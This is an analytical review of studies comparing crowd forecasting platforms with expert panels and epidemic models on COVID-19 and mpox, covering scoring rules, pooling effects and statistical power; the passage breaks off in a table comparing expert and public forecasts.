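# Crowd and Expert Forecasts of COVID-19, and What They Imply for Forecasts About AI

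## The claim and the studies behind it

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites where members of the public estimate how likely future events are. Each site combines its users' estimates on a question into a single prediction, called a crowd forecast. Both sites ran questions on COVID-19 during the pandemic, and a claim has since circulated that their users predicted its course as well as expert epidemiologists did. The claim is relevant to other subjects too, because both sites take forecasts on almost anything. Metaculus' *Contests* page, for example, lists rounds on AI progress alongside the pandemic tournaments.

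People who repeat the claim usually cite McAndrew and Reich (2022), *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, in PLOS Computational Biology. It is the wrong source, because McAndrew and Reich surveyed only experts and did not compare them with users of either website. They combined the experts' predictions and compared the result with the individual experts' predictions and with a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers.

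The study that did use both websites is Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), *Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission, Burden, and Preventive Measures*. It compared the crowd with the Forecast Hub ensemble, which combines the forecasts of computational models that research teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Epidemiologists built many of these models, but a model's output differs from an epidemiologist's judgment. Most of the models worked from reported case and death counts, while an epidemiologist can also take into account news that a state is about to close its schools.

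Readers could easily confuse the two papers, because McAndrew worked on both, both came out in 2022, and both combine many people's probabilities into one forecast. An informal version of the claim predates both papers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A quick and crude comparison* wrote that from about late April 2020, users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open had generally beaten surveys of epidemiologists on forecasts one week ahead. The commenter gave no scores and noted many caveats.

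### The four projects

The evidence comes from four projects. In the first, McAndrew and Reich invited 72 experts to answer 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020. They defined an expert as a researcher who had spent a substantial part of their career building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Forty-one experts took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week.

Metaculus joined this panel's surveys for the last four weeks. In *The Lightning Round Tournament*, an announcement signed "dan", the site promised its users up to eight questions a week, identical to the experts'. Users had 30 hours to answer, from Monday morning to Tuesday afternoon, to match the time the experts had. Metaculus later scored eight of the questions and set aside a ninth because its wording confused people about which day's case count would decide it. A leaderboard for the tournament lists 75 names,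 none with more than four questions.

The vaccine study ran from June to September 2020. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, recruited experts with a background in fields such as virology and microbiology and several years of vaccine, antiviral or related research. They also recruited "trained forecasters", defined as Metaculus users in the top 1% by points, out of roughly 15,000, with at least a year of regular forecasting. Ten experts and 11 trained forecasters took part, in a private area of Metaculus. The study therefore tested a small, selected group and provides little evidence about the crowd on the public site. Such evidence also arrives slowly. When the researchers posted a preprint in June 2021, only 6 of their 26 questions had resolved, meaning that the answer was known and the forecasts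 could be scored. In the journal version, 15 had resolved.

For the two-platform study, Codi and colleagues collected forecasts from January to June 2021 on US cases, hospitalizations, deaths, vaccinations and new variants. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same surveys, reports that the researchers invited 16 infectious-disease experts to forecast on Metaculus, so the crowd there may not have been entirely lay. It also reports that Good Judgment Open users received only the questions on cases and deaths, and started in February, a month after Metaculus users. Staff from both platforms co-wrote both papers.

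| Project | Dates | Who forecast | Comparison | Questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (McAndrew and Reich) | February to May 2020 | 41 infectious-disease modellers | Individual experts; an "unskilled forecaster" | 48 of 73 had measurable answers; 44 used to rank the combined forecast |
| Lightning Round (Metaculus) | April to May 2020 | Metaculus users | The expert panel, on the same questions | 8 |
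| Vaccine study (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu) | June to September 2020 | 10 experts and 11 trained forecasters | Each other | 15 of 26 |
| Two-platform study (Codi and colleagues) | January to June 2021 | 71 Metaculus users and 333 Good Judgment Open users | Forecast Hub ensemble | 33 in all; 12 against the ensemble |

None of these projects compared Good Judgment Open users with epidemiologists or ranked the two platforms against each other. Codi and colleagues merged the two groups of users and left the differences between them to future work. The only direct evidence comparing forecasters with experts comes from the eight Lightning Round questions and the 15 vaccine questions.

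### How the two platforms work

Anyone can open an account on either site. Many questions ask for a number or a date, and users answer these with a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible answer is.

At the time of these studies, Metaculus users started with a bell-shaped curve and a slider underneath it. A square on the slider marked the median, the value that the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. Two circles marked the 25th and 75th percentiles. Dragging the square moved the curve, and dragging the circles apart made it wider. A user who thought things could go in two quite different ways could add a second curve and choose how much weight to give each. Users could combine up to five curves.

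Good Judgment Open divides the possible answers into intervals instead. A question on weekly deaths might offer "fewer than 3,000", "3,000 to 5,000" and so on, and the user gives each interval a probability. The probabilities must add up to one. This is simpler, but it doesn't record where inside an interval the user expects the answer to fall. To merge the two groups' forecasts, the researchers had to convert both kinds into a common list of percentiles.

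Members of the expert panel filled in an online survey instead of using either system. For many questions, they gave only their estimates of the smallest possible, most likely and largest possible values. McAndrew and Reich turned each set of three into a triangular distribution that peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the smallest and largest.

Users of both sites can see the current crowd forecast as soon as they answer, and they receive an email with the outcome and their score when the question resolves. Forecasts on these sites are not independent of one another, since people can move toward the crowd. In the vaccine study, the organizers hid the group's forecast for the first five days of each round to limit this.

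Metaculus displays a "community prediction", which is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In the vaccine and two-platform studies, the researchers instead tested an equally weighted average of the individual forecasts.

Scores give users a reason to try hard, but not always to be honest. A scoring rule is "proper" if people can expect their best score by stating the probabilities they believe. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that Good Judgment Open's rule is not proper. They also argue that tournaments on Metaculus discourage people from sharing information and reward those who distort their probabilities for a better chance at the top few places. The Lightning Round had this structure, but its prizes for the 15 highest scorers were hooded sweatshirts and water bottles, so the distortion may have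 been small.

Good Judgment Open is easy to confuse with the "superforecasters", a title that a research program called the Good Judgment Project gave to roughly the top 2% of its participants. The project's successor company, Good Judgment, runs both a network of superforecasters who answer questions for clients and Good Judgment Open, a public site where people can practice. Some superforecasters also use the public site. In one discussion there, a superforecaster told a newcomer that many beginners were ahead of superforecasters on the leaderboard, and thought luck affected the rankings too much. But most of the site's users have never earned the title, so the result for the 333 people in the two-platform study doesn't show how well superforecasters perform.

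### Combining and scoring forecasts

Researchers in this area usually combine distributions with a linear pool, which some of the papers call a consensus. The pool averages the probabilities that people give each outcome. Researchers can give some people more weight than others, but all of these projects' main pools used equal weights.

To score a forecast, McAndrew and Reich used the log score, and so did the vaccine study. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

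log score = ln(p)

A perfect forecast, with p = 1, scores 0, and all others score below 0. Misplaced confidence is penalized severely. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens, but 2.3 lower if it doesn't (-6.9 instead of -4.6).

For dates and other continuous quantities, p becomes the height of the probability curve at the true value. That height can be more than one, so scores can be positive. It also depends on the units, so the same forecast gets a different score in days than in months. These scores are meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same question. The vaccine study's statistical model accounts for this by giving each question its own baseline.

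Averaging gives a pool an advantage under the log score, even when it adds no new information about the event. Suppose that two people give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their log scores are ln(0.1) = -2.30 and ln(0.5) = -0.69, which average -1.50. The pool averages their probabilities to get 0.3 and scores ln(0.3) = -1.20, which is better than the average of its members' scores.

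The same thing happens with any number of people and any probabilities. The curve of the logarithm bends downward, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality):

ln((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n) ≥ (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n

The pool's score equals the average of the members' scores only when everyone gave the same probability. The more people disagree, the larger the pool's advantage. In the extreme case, one expert's triangular distribution excludes the true value, so that expert's score and the panel's average are both minus infinity. The pool's score is still finite as long as at least one other member allowed for the outcome.

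A pool can still score worse than its best member, as it does here compared with the person who said 0.5. The rule also does not cover medians, such as the one Metaculus displays. If three people say 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, their median scores -2.30, which is worse than the average of their individual scores, -1.57.

So a crowd's pooled forecast will tend to look good next to a typical individual expert's, even if the crowd's members know no more than the expert does. A fair test compares individuals with individuals, or a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts, ideally of similar size. A pool of ten is the average of the ten pools of nine formed by leaving out one member at a time, so by the same inequality it scores at least as well as those smaller pools do on average. A crowd of several hundred therefore has some advantage over a panel of 18, though each additional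 person adds less.

The two-platform study used a different score, the weighted interval score, because the Forecast Hub takes forecasts as lists of percentiles. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecast gives an 80% chance that weekly deaths will be between 5,000 and 7,000, the penalty starts at 2,000, the width of the range. A true number outside the range adds ten times its distance from the nearer end, so a true number of 7,300 would bring the penalty to 5,000. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, here 0.2. A narrower 80% range of 5,500 to 6,500 would have a penalty of only 1,000 if it contained the true number, but 9,000 if the true number was 7,300. The full score is a weighted average over several such ranges, plus a penalty for the distance between the median forecast and the true number.

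Codi and colleagues call their combined forecast a linear pool, but their formula averages percentiles rather than probabilities, and the difference can be large. For example, one person might be sure that deaths will fall between 4,000 and 5,000, and another equally sure of 8,000 to 9,000, with each treating every number in their range as equally likely. A true linear pool puts half the probability in each range. Averaging the percentiles puts all of it between 6,000 and 7,000, where neither person expected the answer to be. Even so, a forecast made by averaging percentiles never has a worse weighted interval score than its members have on average. This is a built-in advantage, but the Forecast Hub ensemble also combined up to 48 models, so the comparison was fair in this respect.

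Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use, for instance when the ranges are so wide that almost any outcome would fit. Checking calibration takes many questions, so a good score on a single question doesn't establish it. Over eight unrelated questions, about as many as Metaculus scored in the Lightning Round, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would have a 57% chance of missing at least once.

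## Direct tests of forecasters against experts in 2020

In the Lightning Round, Metaculus users competed against the panel of infectious-disease modellers that McAndrew and Reich surveyed. Matching the panel is impressive only if its members forecast well.

### How well the expert panel did

At the start of each of 13 weeks, the panel predicted how many total confirmed cases the United States would have by the coming Sunday. McAndrew and Reich found that the median of the pooled forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% too high in the other nine.

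The experts began to receive feedback on their earlier predictions on March 9, which may have helped them. But the task also became easier. In March the total was doubling every few days, while between May 3 and May 10 it rose only from 1,152,006 to 1,322,807. Someone who predicted no new cases for that week would have been only 13% too low. The 2.5% figure is also an average of errors in both directions, which partly cancel out.

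Individual experts were less reliable than the pool. On the case questions, the median expert scored worse than the "unskilled forecaster" in each of the first five surveys, but better in seven of the last eight. The benchmark was not very demanding, although in the early surveys its range of possible answers ran from the lowest to the highest value that any expert had proposed.

The experts also underestimated how far the virus had already spread. In surveys from March 2 to April 27, their median estimate of the share of infections confirmed as cases ranged from 6% to 16%. Most models that researchers fitted a year later put the number of infections much higher than the experts had, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for early March. Models published in early 2020 had also put infections too low. Underestimating infections would help explain why the experts' first case forecasts were too low.

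Five of the surveys, from March 16 to May 4, asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The pool's median ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, about a half to a quarter below the COVID Tracking Project's December 31 count of 336,802. Still, in mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pool put the chance of more than 250,000 at about 45%. A model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

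McAndrew and Reich also compared the pool with the individual experts on 44 questions, and it ranked in the top half 36 times. On average it ranked at the 73rd percentile, higher than any expert who completed ten or more surveys. Some of this comes from the log score, which favors averaged forecasts. Giving more weight to experts with better records didn't significantly improve the forecasts, because few experts stayed accurate from one survey to the next.

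All 13 of the pool's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the true number. McAndrew and Reich took this as a sign that the ranges were "perhaps too broad", but on its own it is weak evidence. If the weeks were independent, perfectly calibrated ranges would produce 13 hits about 25% of the time (0.9¹³), and ranges wide enough to capture the truth 99% of the time would do so about 88% of the time. In this example, the result favors "too wide" over "just right" by a factor of 3.5 at most, because the weeks were probably not independent. Many of the same people were forecasting the same outbreak, and correlated errors make a perfect run more likely even when the ranges are well calibrated.

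### The March 2020 comparison

A much harsher judgment of the experts circulated at the end of March 2020, when Katherine Milkman, a behavioral scientist, drew attention on Twitter to a chart of the panel's forecasts on the news site FiveThirtyEight. The experts' average estimate was about 20,000 cases, but the count on the date they were asked about was 122,653, about six times as many. According to *A quick and crude comparison*, only 3 of the 18 experts gave 80% ranges that included the outcome.

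The post originally added that about 14 of the 18 ranges should have contained the outcome if the experts were calibrated. Its author withdrew this claim after a reader, Daniel Filan, pointed out the mistake. People who forecast the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so calibration has to be checked across many questions. For example, if 18 people forecast the roll of a 100-sided die and all sensibly give a range of 10 to 90, the roll will fall inside everyone's range or no one's. The author still thought some of the ranges were so narrow that the experts who gave them must have been overconfident, which is a fair criticism if the chart was correct.

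FiveThirtyEight may have put the wrong date on the forecasts. Some readers said it had, but one of its journalists maintained that the chart was right. The panel's regular case question asked about the coming Sunday. A forecast of 20,000 most likely came from the March 16 survey, in which case the regular question would have been about March 22. Comparing that forecast with an end-of-month count would make the experts look far worse than they were.

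McAndrew and Reich's published results also fit poorly with an error this large on the regular question. A forecast of 20,000 is 84% below 122,653. The March 16 survey was the fifth, so it is one of the nine whose average error was 2.5%. The other eight medians would have had to be about 13% too high on average to offset that error. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the chart could have shown answers to a separate question about a later date.

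Whatever the date, the comparison doesn't show that a crowd would have done better. The post concludes that comparing the experts' forecasts directly with Metaculus forecasts wasn't feasible, because Metaculus users had not answered the same question.

### The Lightning Round

Three weeks later, on April 20, Metaculus users began answering the same questions as the panel. Metaculus published the results in a notebook on its site.

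Of the eight questions that resolved clearly, four asked people to divide their probability among intervals. Metaculus scored these with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the correct interval and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On the question about US cases by May 10, Metaculus users gave the correct interval a 63% probability. The squared difference is (1 - 0.63)², or 0.14, and the probabilities they put on the wrong intervals add 0.08, for a score of 0.22. The experts gave the correct interval 24% and scored 0.71. Spreading probability evenly over five intervals would always score 0.80.

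On the other four questions, Metaculus measured how far each group's median was from the outcome, as a percentage of the outcome.

| Question | Experts | Metaculus users | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases on May 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Metaculus |
| US cases on May 10 | 0.71 | 0.22 | Metaculus |
| Week 4, question 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | Metaculus |
| Week 1, question 6 | 0.58 | 0.26 | Metaculus |
| US deaths by May 9 (72,527) | 69,945 (3.6% off) | 63,700 (12.2% off) | Experts |
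| Illinois deaths by May 9 (3,349) | 2,784 (16.9% off) | 2,570 (23.3% off) | Experts |
| Louisiana deaths by May 9 (2,267) | 2,814 (24.1% off) | 2,200 (3.0% off) | Metaculus |
| Georgia daily cases, week of May 9 (659) | 1,044 (58.4% off) | 702 (6.5% off) | Metaculus |
| *Set aside:* US cases on April 26 | 0.73 | 1.10 | Experts |

Metaculus users won all four interval questions, with an average score of 0.30 against the experts' 0.66. (The notebook gives two scores for the experts in week 4, 0.67 and 0.77, but Metaculus users did much better than either.) Each group won two of the four questions on medians, although the average error was 11% for Metaculus users and 26% for the experts.

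Most of that difference in average error comes from Georgia, where the comparison is questionable. McAndrew and Reich had asked the panel for two forecasts, which were 1,044 if the state kept loosening its restrictions and 487 if it didn't. Metaculus scored the first. McAndrew and Reich considered the second scenario closer to what happened, because on April 30 Georgia extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk. The forecast of 487 is 26% below Metaculus' figure of 659, and using it would reduce the experts' average error to 18%. Without the Georgia question, the average error is 15% for the experts and 13% for Metaculus users.

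The experts did better than Metaculus users on the question that Metaculus excluded for its confusing wording. Read literally, the question asked for the case count for April 25 rather than April 26, and the Metaculus users' combined forecast mixed answers to both versions. Metaculus had a good reason to exclude the question, but doing so also favored its own users. With the question included, Metaculus users still have the better average on the interval questions, 0.46 to the experts' 0.68.

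The order in which the questions resolved explains some conflicting reports from the time. One forum user compared the experts with Metaculus users after the first joint survey and reported that the experts had done slightly better overall. The user later added that, with more data, Metaculus users were ahead. The scores show the same reversal, with experts winning three of the five questions from the first week, counting the ambiguous one, and none of the four from later weeks.

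The Lightning Round also provides better evidence that the panel's ranges were too wide. By then its medians for weekly cases were close to the truth on average, yet on the two questions about early May it gave the correct interval a probability of only 27% and 24%. Pooling forecasts tends to widen the range, because the combined forecast includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among the experts. Metaculus' ranges on the other questions were 27% narrower than the panel's on average. So the panel may have lost on the interval questions mainly because its forecasts were too spread out, rather than because its members knew less about the epidemic.

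Generalists may predict politics better than epidemiologists do, as people sometimes suggest, but that is unlikely to explain their good results on weekly cases. Infected people take several days to develop symptoms, and then need more time to get a test and a result, so a policy announced on Tuesday can have little effect on the count by Sunday. Over such a short period, the count depends mainly on how many people are already infected, how much testing will change and when the authorities will update their data.

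Winning six questions out of eight is also weak evidence of greater skill. If the groups were equally good and the questions independent, one group or the other would win at least six about 29% of the time. The questions were not really independent, because at least two were about the same running total a week apart and three were about deaths by the same date.

### The vaccine study

The second direct test covered vaccine and treatment development rather than the weekly course of the epidemic. Each month, experts and trained forecasters answered five to eight questions, such as when regulators would approve a vaccine and how effective it would be.

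The two groups began at similar sizes, but the experts gradually dropped out. According to McAndrew's slides, *Consensus probabilistic predictions of the timing, efficacy, and safety*, the four surveys had, in order, 8, 7, 5 and 3 experts and 9, 8, 6 and 9 trained forecasters. By September, at most three experts were being compared with up to nine forecasters, so averaging could help the forecasters more.

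In the preprint, McAndrew and colleagues compared the groups on the six questions that had resolved. They ranked all the forecasts on each question from worst to best by log score and divided each rank by the number of forecasts, so the best received 1 and one in the middle about 0.5. The trained forecasters' pool averaged 0.56, the experts' pool 0.53, and a joint pool of everyone 0.58. Individual trained forecasters averaged 0.56 and individual experts 0.48, with very large differences within each group.

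Each group's pooled forecast was more accurate than the other's on three of the six questions. The trained forecasters did better on both questions about efficacy and on the number of vaccine candidates in human trials by August. The experts did better on both questions about approval dates, and on when a treatment would be shown to improve survival. Six questions are too few to establish a pattern, but one might have expected the opposite result if specialists knew the science and generalists were better at judging institutions.

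The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the log scores to estimate the average differences between the groups. Trained forecasters scored highest, followed by the pools and then the experts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers still suggested that accuracy might depend more on good forecasting habits than on knowledge of the subject.

In the journal version, McAndrew and colleagues had 15 resolved questions and 234 log scores, and they found the same order and again no significant difference. Whether a score came from an expert, a trained forecaster or a pool explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores. Including the differences between questions raised this to 43%, so scores depended far more on the question than on the group. The three pools differed little.

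The fifteen questions also provide less evidence than fifteen independent questions would, because most of them depended on the success of one product, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Several were about when regulators would approve a vaccine, for different regions or types of approval, and others were about how effective the first approved vaccine would be. Someone who was optimistic about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in the summer of 2020 would have done well on many of the questions.

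### Why a tie doesn't show equal skill

A non-significant difference between two groups' scores means that the scores could easily have come from equally skilled groups. If the study is small, they could also have come from groups that differ a great deal in skill, so the result does not show that the groups were equally good.

The 3 to 3 split hardly helps to tell whether the two groups were equally good or one was clearly better. Two equally good groups would split six independent questions evenly about 31% of the time. If one group were good enough to win two questions out of three in the long run, an even split would still happen about 22% of the time. With three wins in six, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of questions on which trained forecasters would beat experts in the long run is about 12% to 88%.

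A study would need about 70 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a group that wins two-thirds of the time. Showing that two groups are about equal is harder. The researchers would have to decide what difference is too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they treated any win rate between 40% and 60% as about equal, they would need about 100 independent questions, even if each group won exactly half.

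The design of the vaccine study also made a tie more likely. After the first five days of each round, members of both groups could see the joint forecast and revise their own. They could also read one another's comments. An expert who revised toward the joint forecast moved partly toward the trained forecasters, and vice versa. This would tend to hide a difference in skill between the groups. McAndrew and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they designed the project to inform the public and health officials, not as a rigorous test of accuracy.

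Two groups can tie even if both forecast poorly. In June 2020, the joint pool gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by December 10, and its median date for that result was August 13, 2021. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine met the condition on December 10, 2020, with a reported efficacy of 95%. It is not very surprising for a single event with a 12% forecast to happen, but the pool was also too pessimistic on other questions. In August, its median estimate for the efficacy of a vaccine approved for emergency use was 50%. In June, its median date for the first treatment shown to improve survival was March 2021, but the steroid dexamethasone met that condition on July 17, 2020.

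The pool did better on the efficacy of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, with a median forecast of 55% against a reported 61%. Its forecasts of approval dates also improved as approval neared. In June, the median forecast for the first approval in the United States or European Union was May 2021. By September, the median forecast for emergency approval in the United States was January 2021, about a month later than the actual date.

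## Crowds against epidemic models, and other pandemic comparisons

The 2020 tests compared people's forecasts with other people's. By early 2021, researchers could also compare them with forecasts from computational models, because dozens of teams were submitting these to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Some models were statistical and extended patterns in past counts. Others divided the population into groups, such as people who could still catch the virus, those who had it and those who had recovered, and calculated how quickly people would move between groups.

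### The two-platform study

Codi and colleagues surveyed Metaculus and Good Judgment Open users once a month from January to June 2021. Each survey stayed open for about 12 days, and most questions were about a week that ended one to three weeks after the survey closed. For each of the six surveys, the researchers compared the crowd with the Forecast Hub ensemble on weekly US cases and weekly US deaths, which gave 12 comparisons.

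The results were close. The crowd's median was closer than the ensemble's to the actual number on three of the six case forecasts and four of the six death forecasts. On cases, the average error was 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the ensemble. On deaths, it was 7% for the crowd and 10% for the ensemble. If the two were equally good and the comparisons independent, the crowd's median would be closer in at least 7 of the 12 about 39% of the time.

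Codi and colleagues described the crowd's forecasts in their abstract as "often outperforming computational models", but in their discussion they claimed only "similar accuracy", which fits the numbers better.

The crowd's average error on cases also depends heavily on two surveys, January (58%) and May (73%), which together make up about two-thirds of its total error. If the May error had been 68%, the crowd's average would have been lower than the ensemble's.

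On other quantities, the crowd's accuracy varied a great deal. Its error on the number of people with a first vaccine dose fell from 18% in the first survey to 2% in the last, and its error on hospitalizations fell from 60% to 15%. But on the share of variants able to evade antibodies, its error averaged 57%. In June the error was 153%, or 14 percentage points, which means the crowd expected about 23% when the true figure was about 9%. Codi and colleagues suggested that people had little information on which to base forecasts about variants, whereas cases, hospitalizations and deaths can each be used to help predict the others.

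Percentage errors fell over the six months for most quantities, but this is weak evidence that the forecasters were learning. The weighted interval score showed no clear trend, and Codi and colleagues acknowledged that falling case and death counts may have affected the percentage errors.

The forecast that nearly tied with the ensemble combined the users' predictions, so we can infer little from it about a typical user's accuracy. The crowd's median was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual predictions overall and 75% of those on deaths. In the companion paper, McAndrew and colleagues found that individual people scored slightly worse on average than individual models.

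It is also unclear which forecasters deserve the credit, because Codi and colleagues didn't report separate results for the two platforms or for the experts among the Metaculus users. Good Judgment Open users made about three-quarters of the predictions on cases and deaths, counting revisions, so the comparison with the models mostly reflects their forecasts.

### Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom

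Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran a longer comparison from October 2020 to March 2021, reported in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). They collected weekly human forecasts of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead and compared them with an ensemble of the models, five on average, that other teams had submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub.

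The study's "crowd" was very different from the one on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. It had 32 members, 17 of whom described themselves as experts. The researchers recruited mostly at their own center for infectious-disease modelling in London. A typical forecast combined the predictions of only six people. The study therefore mainly tests whether people close to epidemic modelling do better with their models or without them.

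Two weeks ahead, the crowd predicted cases better than the ensemble of epidemic models did, but predicted deaths worse. The crowd's weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 0.89 times the ensemble's on cases and 1.26 times the ensemble's on deaths.

Bosse and colleagues thought people might forecast cases well because they know things that are hard to put into a model. For example, Germany introduced a partial lockdown on November 2, 2020, and tightened its criteria for testing on November 11. Neither the crowd nor the models predicted that cases would peak that month, but the crowd was the quickest to adjust afterwards.

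Deaths are easier to calculate, because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already among the reported cases. Bosse and colleagues built a model that uses this relationship. In simplified weekly form, it is:

deaths in week t = f × (w₁ × cases in week t−1 + w₂ × cases in week t−2 + …)

Here f is the share of reported cases that end in death, and the weights w, which add up to 1, describe how long after the report those deaths occur. If 2% of cases end in death and the country has reported 100,000 cases a week for some time, the model predicts 2,000 deaths a week. This model slightly outperformed the crowd two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks ahead, it relied increasingly on predicted cases instead of reported ones, and the crowd did better.

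The crowd was also badly overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The models' ranges were too narrow as well, but less so.

Codi and colleagues noted that their crowd, by contrast, was more accurate on deaths than on cases. But so were the US models, with average errors of 10% on deaths and 32.8% on cases, so deaths may simply have been easier to predict. The real disagreement is over whether people or models forecast deaths better, and the US evidence on that consists of six forecasts.

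The pattern didn't clearly reappear in a British study, where the result depended on how the researchers calculated the scores. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues reported on a 13-week public tournament in the summer of 2021, with prizes of up to £100. Ninety people took part, but at least half forecast only once, and the researchers themselves made 22% of the forecasts.

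| Source | Country | Measure | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codi and colleagues | United States | Average error, crowd against models | 33.5% against 32.8% | 7% against 10% |
| Bosse and colleagues | Germany and Poland | Crowd's score divided by models' score | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Bosse and colleagues | United Kingdom | The same, on the ordinary scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Bosse and colleagues | United Kingdom | The same, on a logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

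*The European figures are for forecasts two weeks ahead. Values below 1 favor the crowd.*

On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 200,000 cases when the truth is 100,000 counts 20 times as heavily as a forecast of 5,000 when the truth is 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two count the same because both are wrong by a factor of two. British cases peaked in July 2021, and both the crowd and the models then predicted far too many. The models' forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's, so they were penalized less on the ordinary scale when cases fell. On the logarithmic scale, they were penalized more for underestimating the earlier rise. The ordinary scale might be more useful for planning hospital beds, and the logarithmic scale for early warning of a new wave.

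The British comparison also partly compares the crowd with itself, because the European Forecast Hub included the crowd's forecast in its official ensemble, which typically combined nine or ten forecasts. This would tend to understate the difference between the crowd and the other forecasts.

### Combining people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, combining them could be better than choosing between them. Bosse and colleagues recalculated the ensemble for Germany and Poland with their crowd's forecasts included. Its case forecasts improved at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead, but its death forecasts mostly got worse.

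McAndrew and colleagues tried something similar with the US data. Their main difficulty was missing forecasts. By the Forecast Hub's deadlines, the average person was missing 71% of the 12 forecasts on cases and deaths, compared with 34% for the average model. They tested ten ways of filling the gaps, combining two rules about whom to include with five methods of estimating the missing values. The simplest method replaced a missing forecast with the median of those that others had submitted.

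Adding people's forecasts to the models' forecasts improved the score for cases with some of these methods, but for deaths it mostly made no difference or made the forecasts worse. McAndrew and colleagues rightly called the results exploratory. In their preprint, the best method for cases used decision trees and improved the average score by 6,111, but in the journal version the best method used medians and improved it by 8,624. With ten methods and only six surveys, one or two methods could easily look good by luck.

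The preprint gives a p-value of 0.043 for its best method. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09, and correcting for the number of methods tried would raise it further.

McAndrew and colleagues gave more emphasis to a simpler version, which left out anyone with a missing forecast and weighted everyone else equally. This version avoids the problem of choosing among ten methods, and it improved the case forecasts. But the improvement was about a third as large as the best method's, and in the preprint it wasn't statistically significant.

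The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than both only if one is too high and the other too low. In all six surveys, the crowd's and the models' median forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low. Averaging them could therefore only protect against relying on the worse forecast, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Cases and deaths were falling for most of the study, so it provides little evidence about how a combination would perform at the start of a new wave.

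### The 2022 mpox outbreak

Human forecasters may be most useful early in an outbreak, when models have little data. Mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, began spreading in many new countries in May 2022, and Metaculus users were forecasting it within two weeks of the first case reported in London. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, evaluated 1,275 forecasts from 442 people.

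They compared the crowd with three simple models. One assumed that the count would stay near its latest value, one allowed a simple trend, and one assumed that cases would keep doubling at a steady rate. The crowd beat all three when forecasting two to eight weeks ahead, but the model with no trend beat the crowd at one week.

This was an easier test than a comparison with the Forecast Hub ensemble. The questions were about running totals, such as all cases so far in Canada, which are almost certain to rise in a growing outbreak. A model that predicts no change will therefore be too low, and by a larger amount the further ahead it forecasts. McAndrew and colleagues described the three models as baselines, not as serious attempts to predict the outbreak.

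The crowd's forecasts also had obvious faults. Most individuals underestimated how far the disease would spread. A week before the Canadian question resolved, the crowd still gave a 10% chance that the total would be 38 cases or fewer, although Canada already had 260. Metaculus collected some of the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a curve that looks reasonable can hide a long tail of very high numbers. These tails may have improved the crowd's scores by covering outcomes that its members hadn't meant to predict.

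### Experts and the general public

Some of the pandemic studies compared experts directly with other people. In the British tournament, 21 of the 90 participants said they had professional experience in infectious-disease modelling or a related field. Bosse and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts into one pool and everyone else's into another. In a typical week, the expert pool had about eight people and the other pool about eleven.

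Neither the experts nor the non-experts consistently forecast better. On cases two weeks ahead, the experts' pooled forecast scored 1% better than the non-experts' on the ordinary scale and about 5% better on the logarithmic scale. On deaths, it scored about 10% better on the ordinary scale but about 22% worse on the logarithmic scale. The experts' 90% ranges for cases contained the true number in 10 of 13 weeks, compared with 7 for the non-experts. A pool of everyone's forecasts scored better than either group's pool alone.

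*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a much larger survey, in which experts clearly outperformed laypeople. In April 2020, 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public answered four questions about the end of 2020.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median |
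|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
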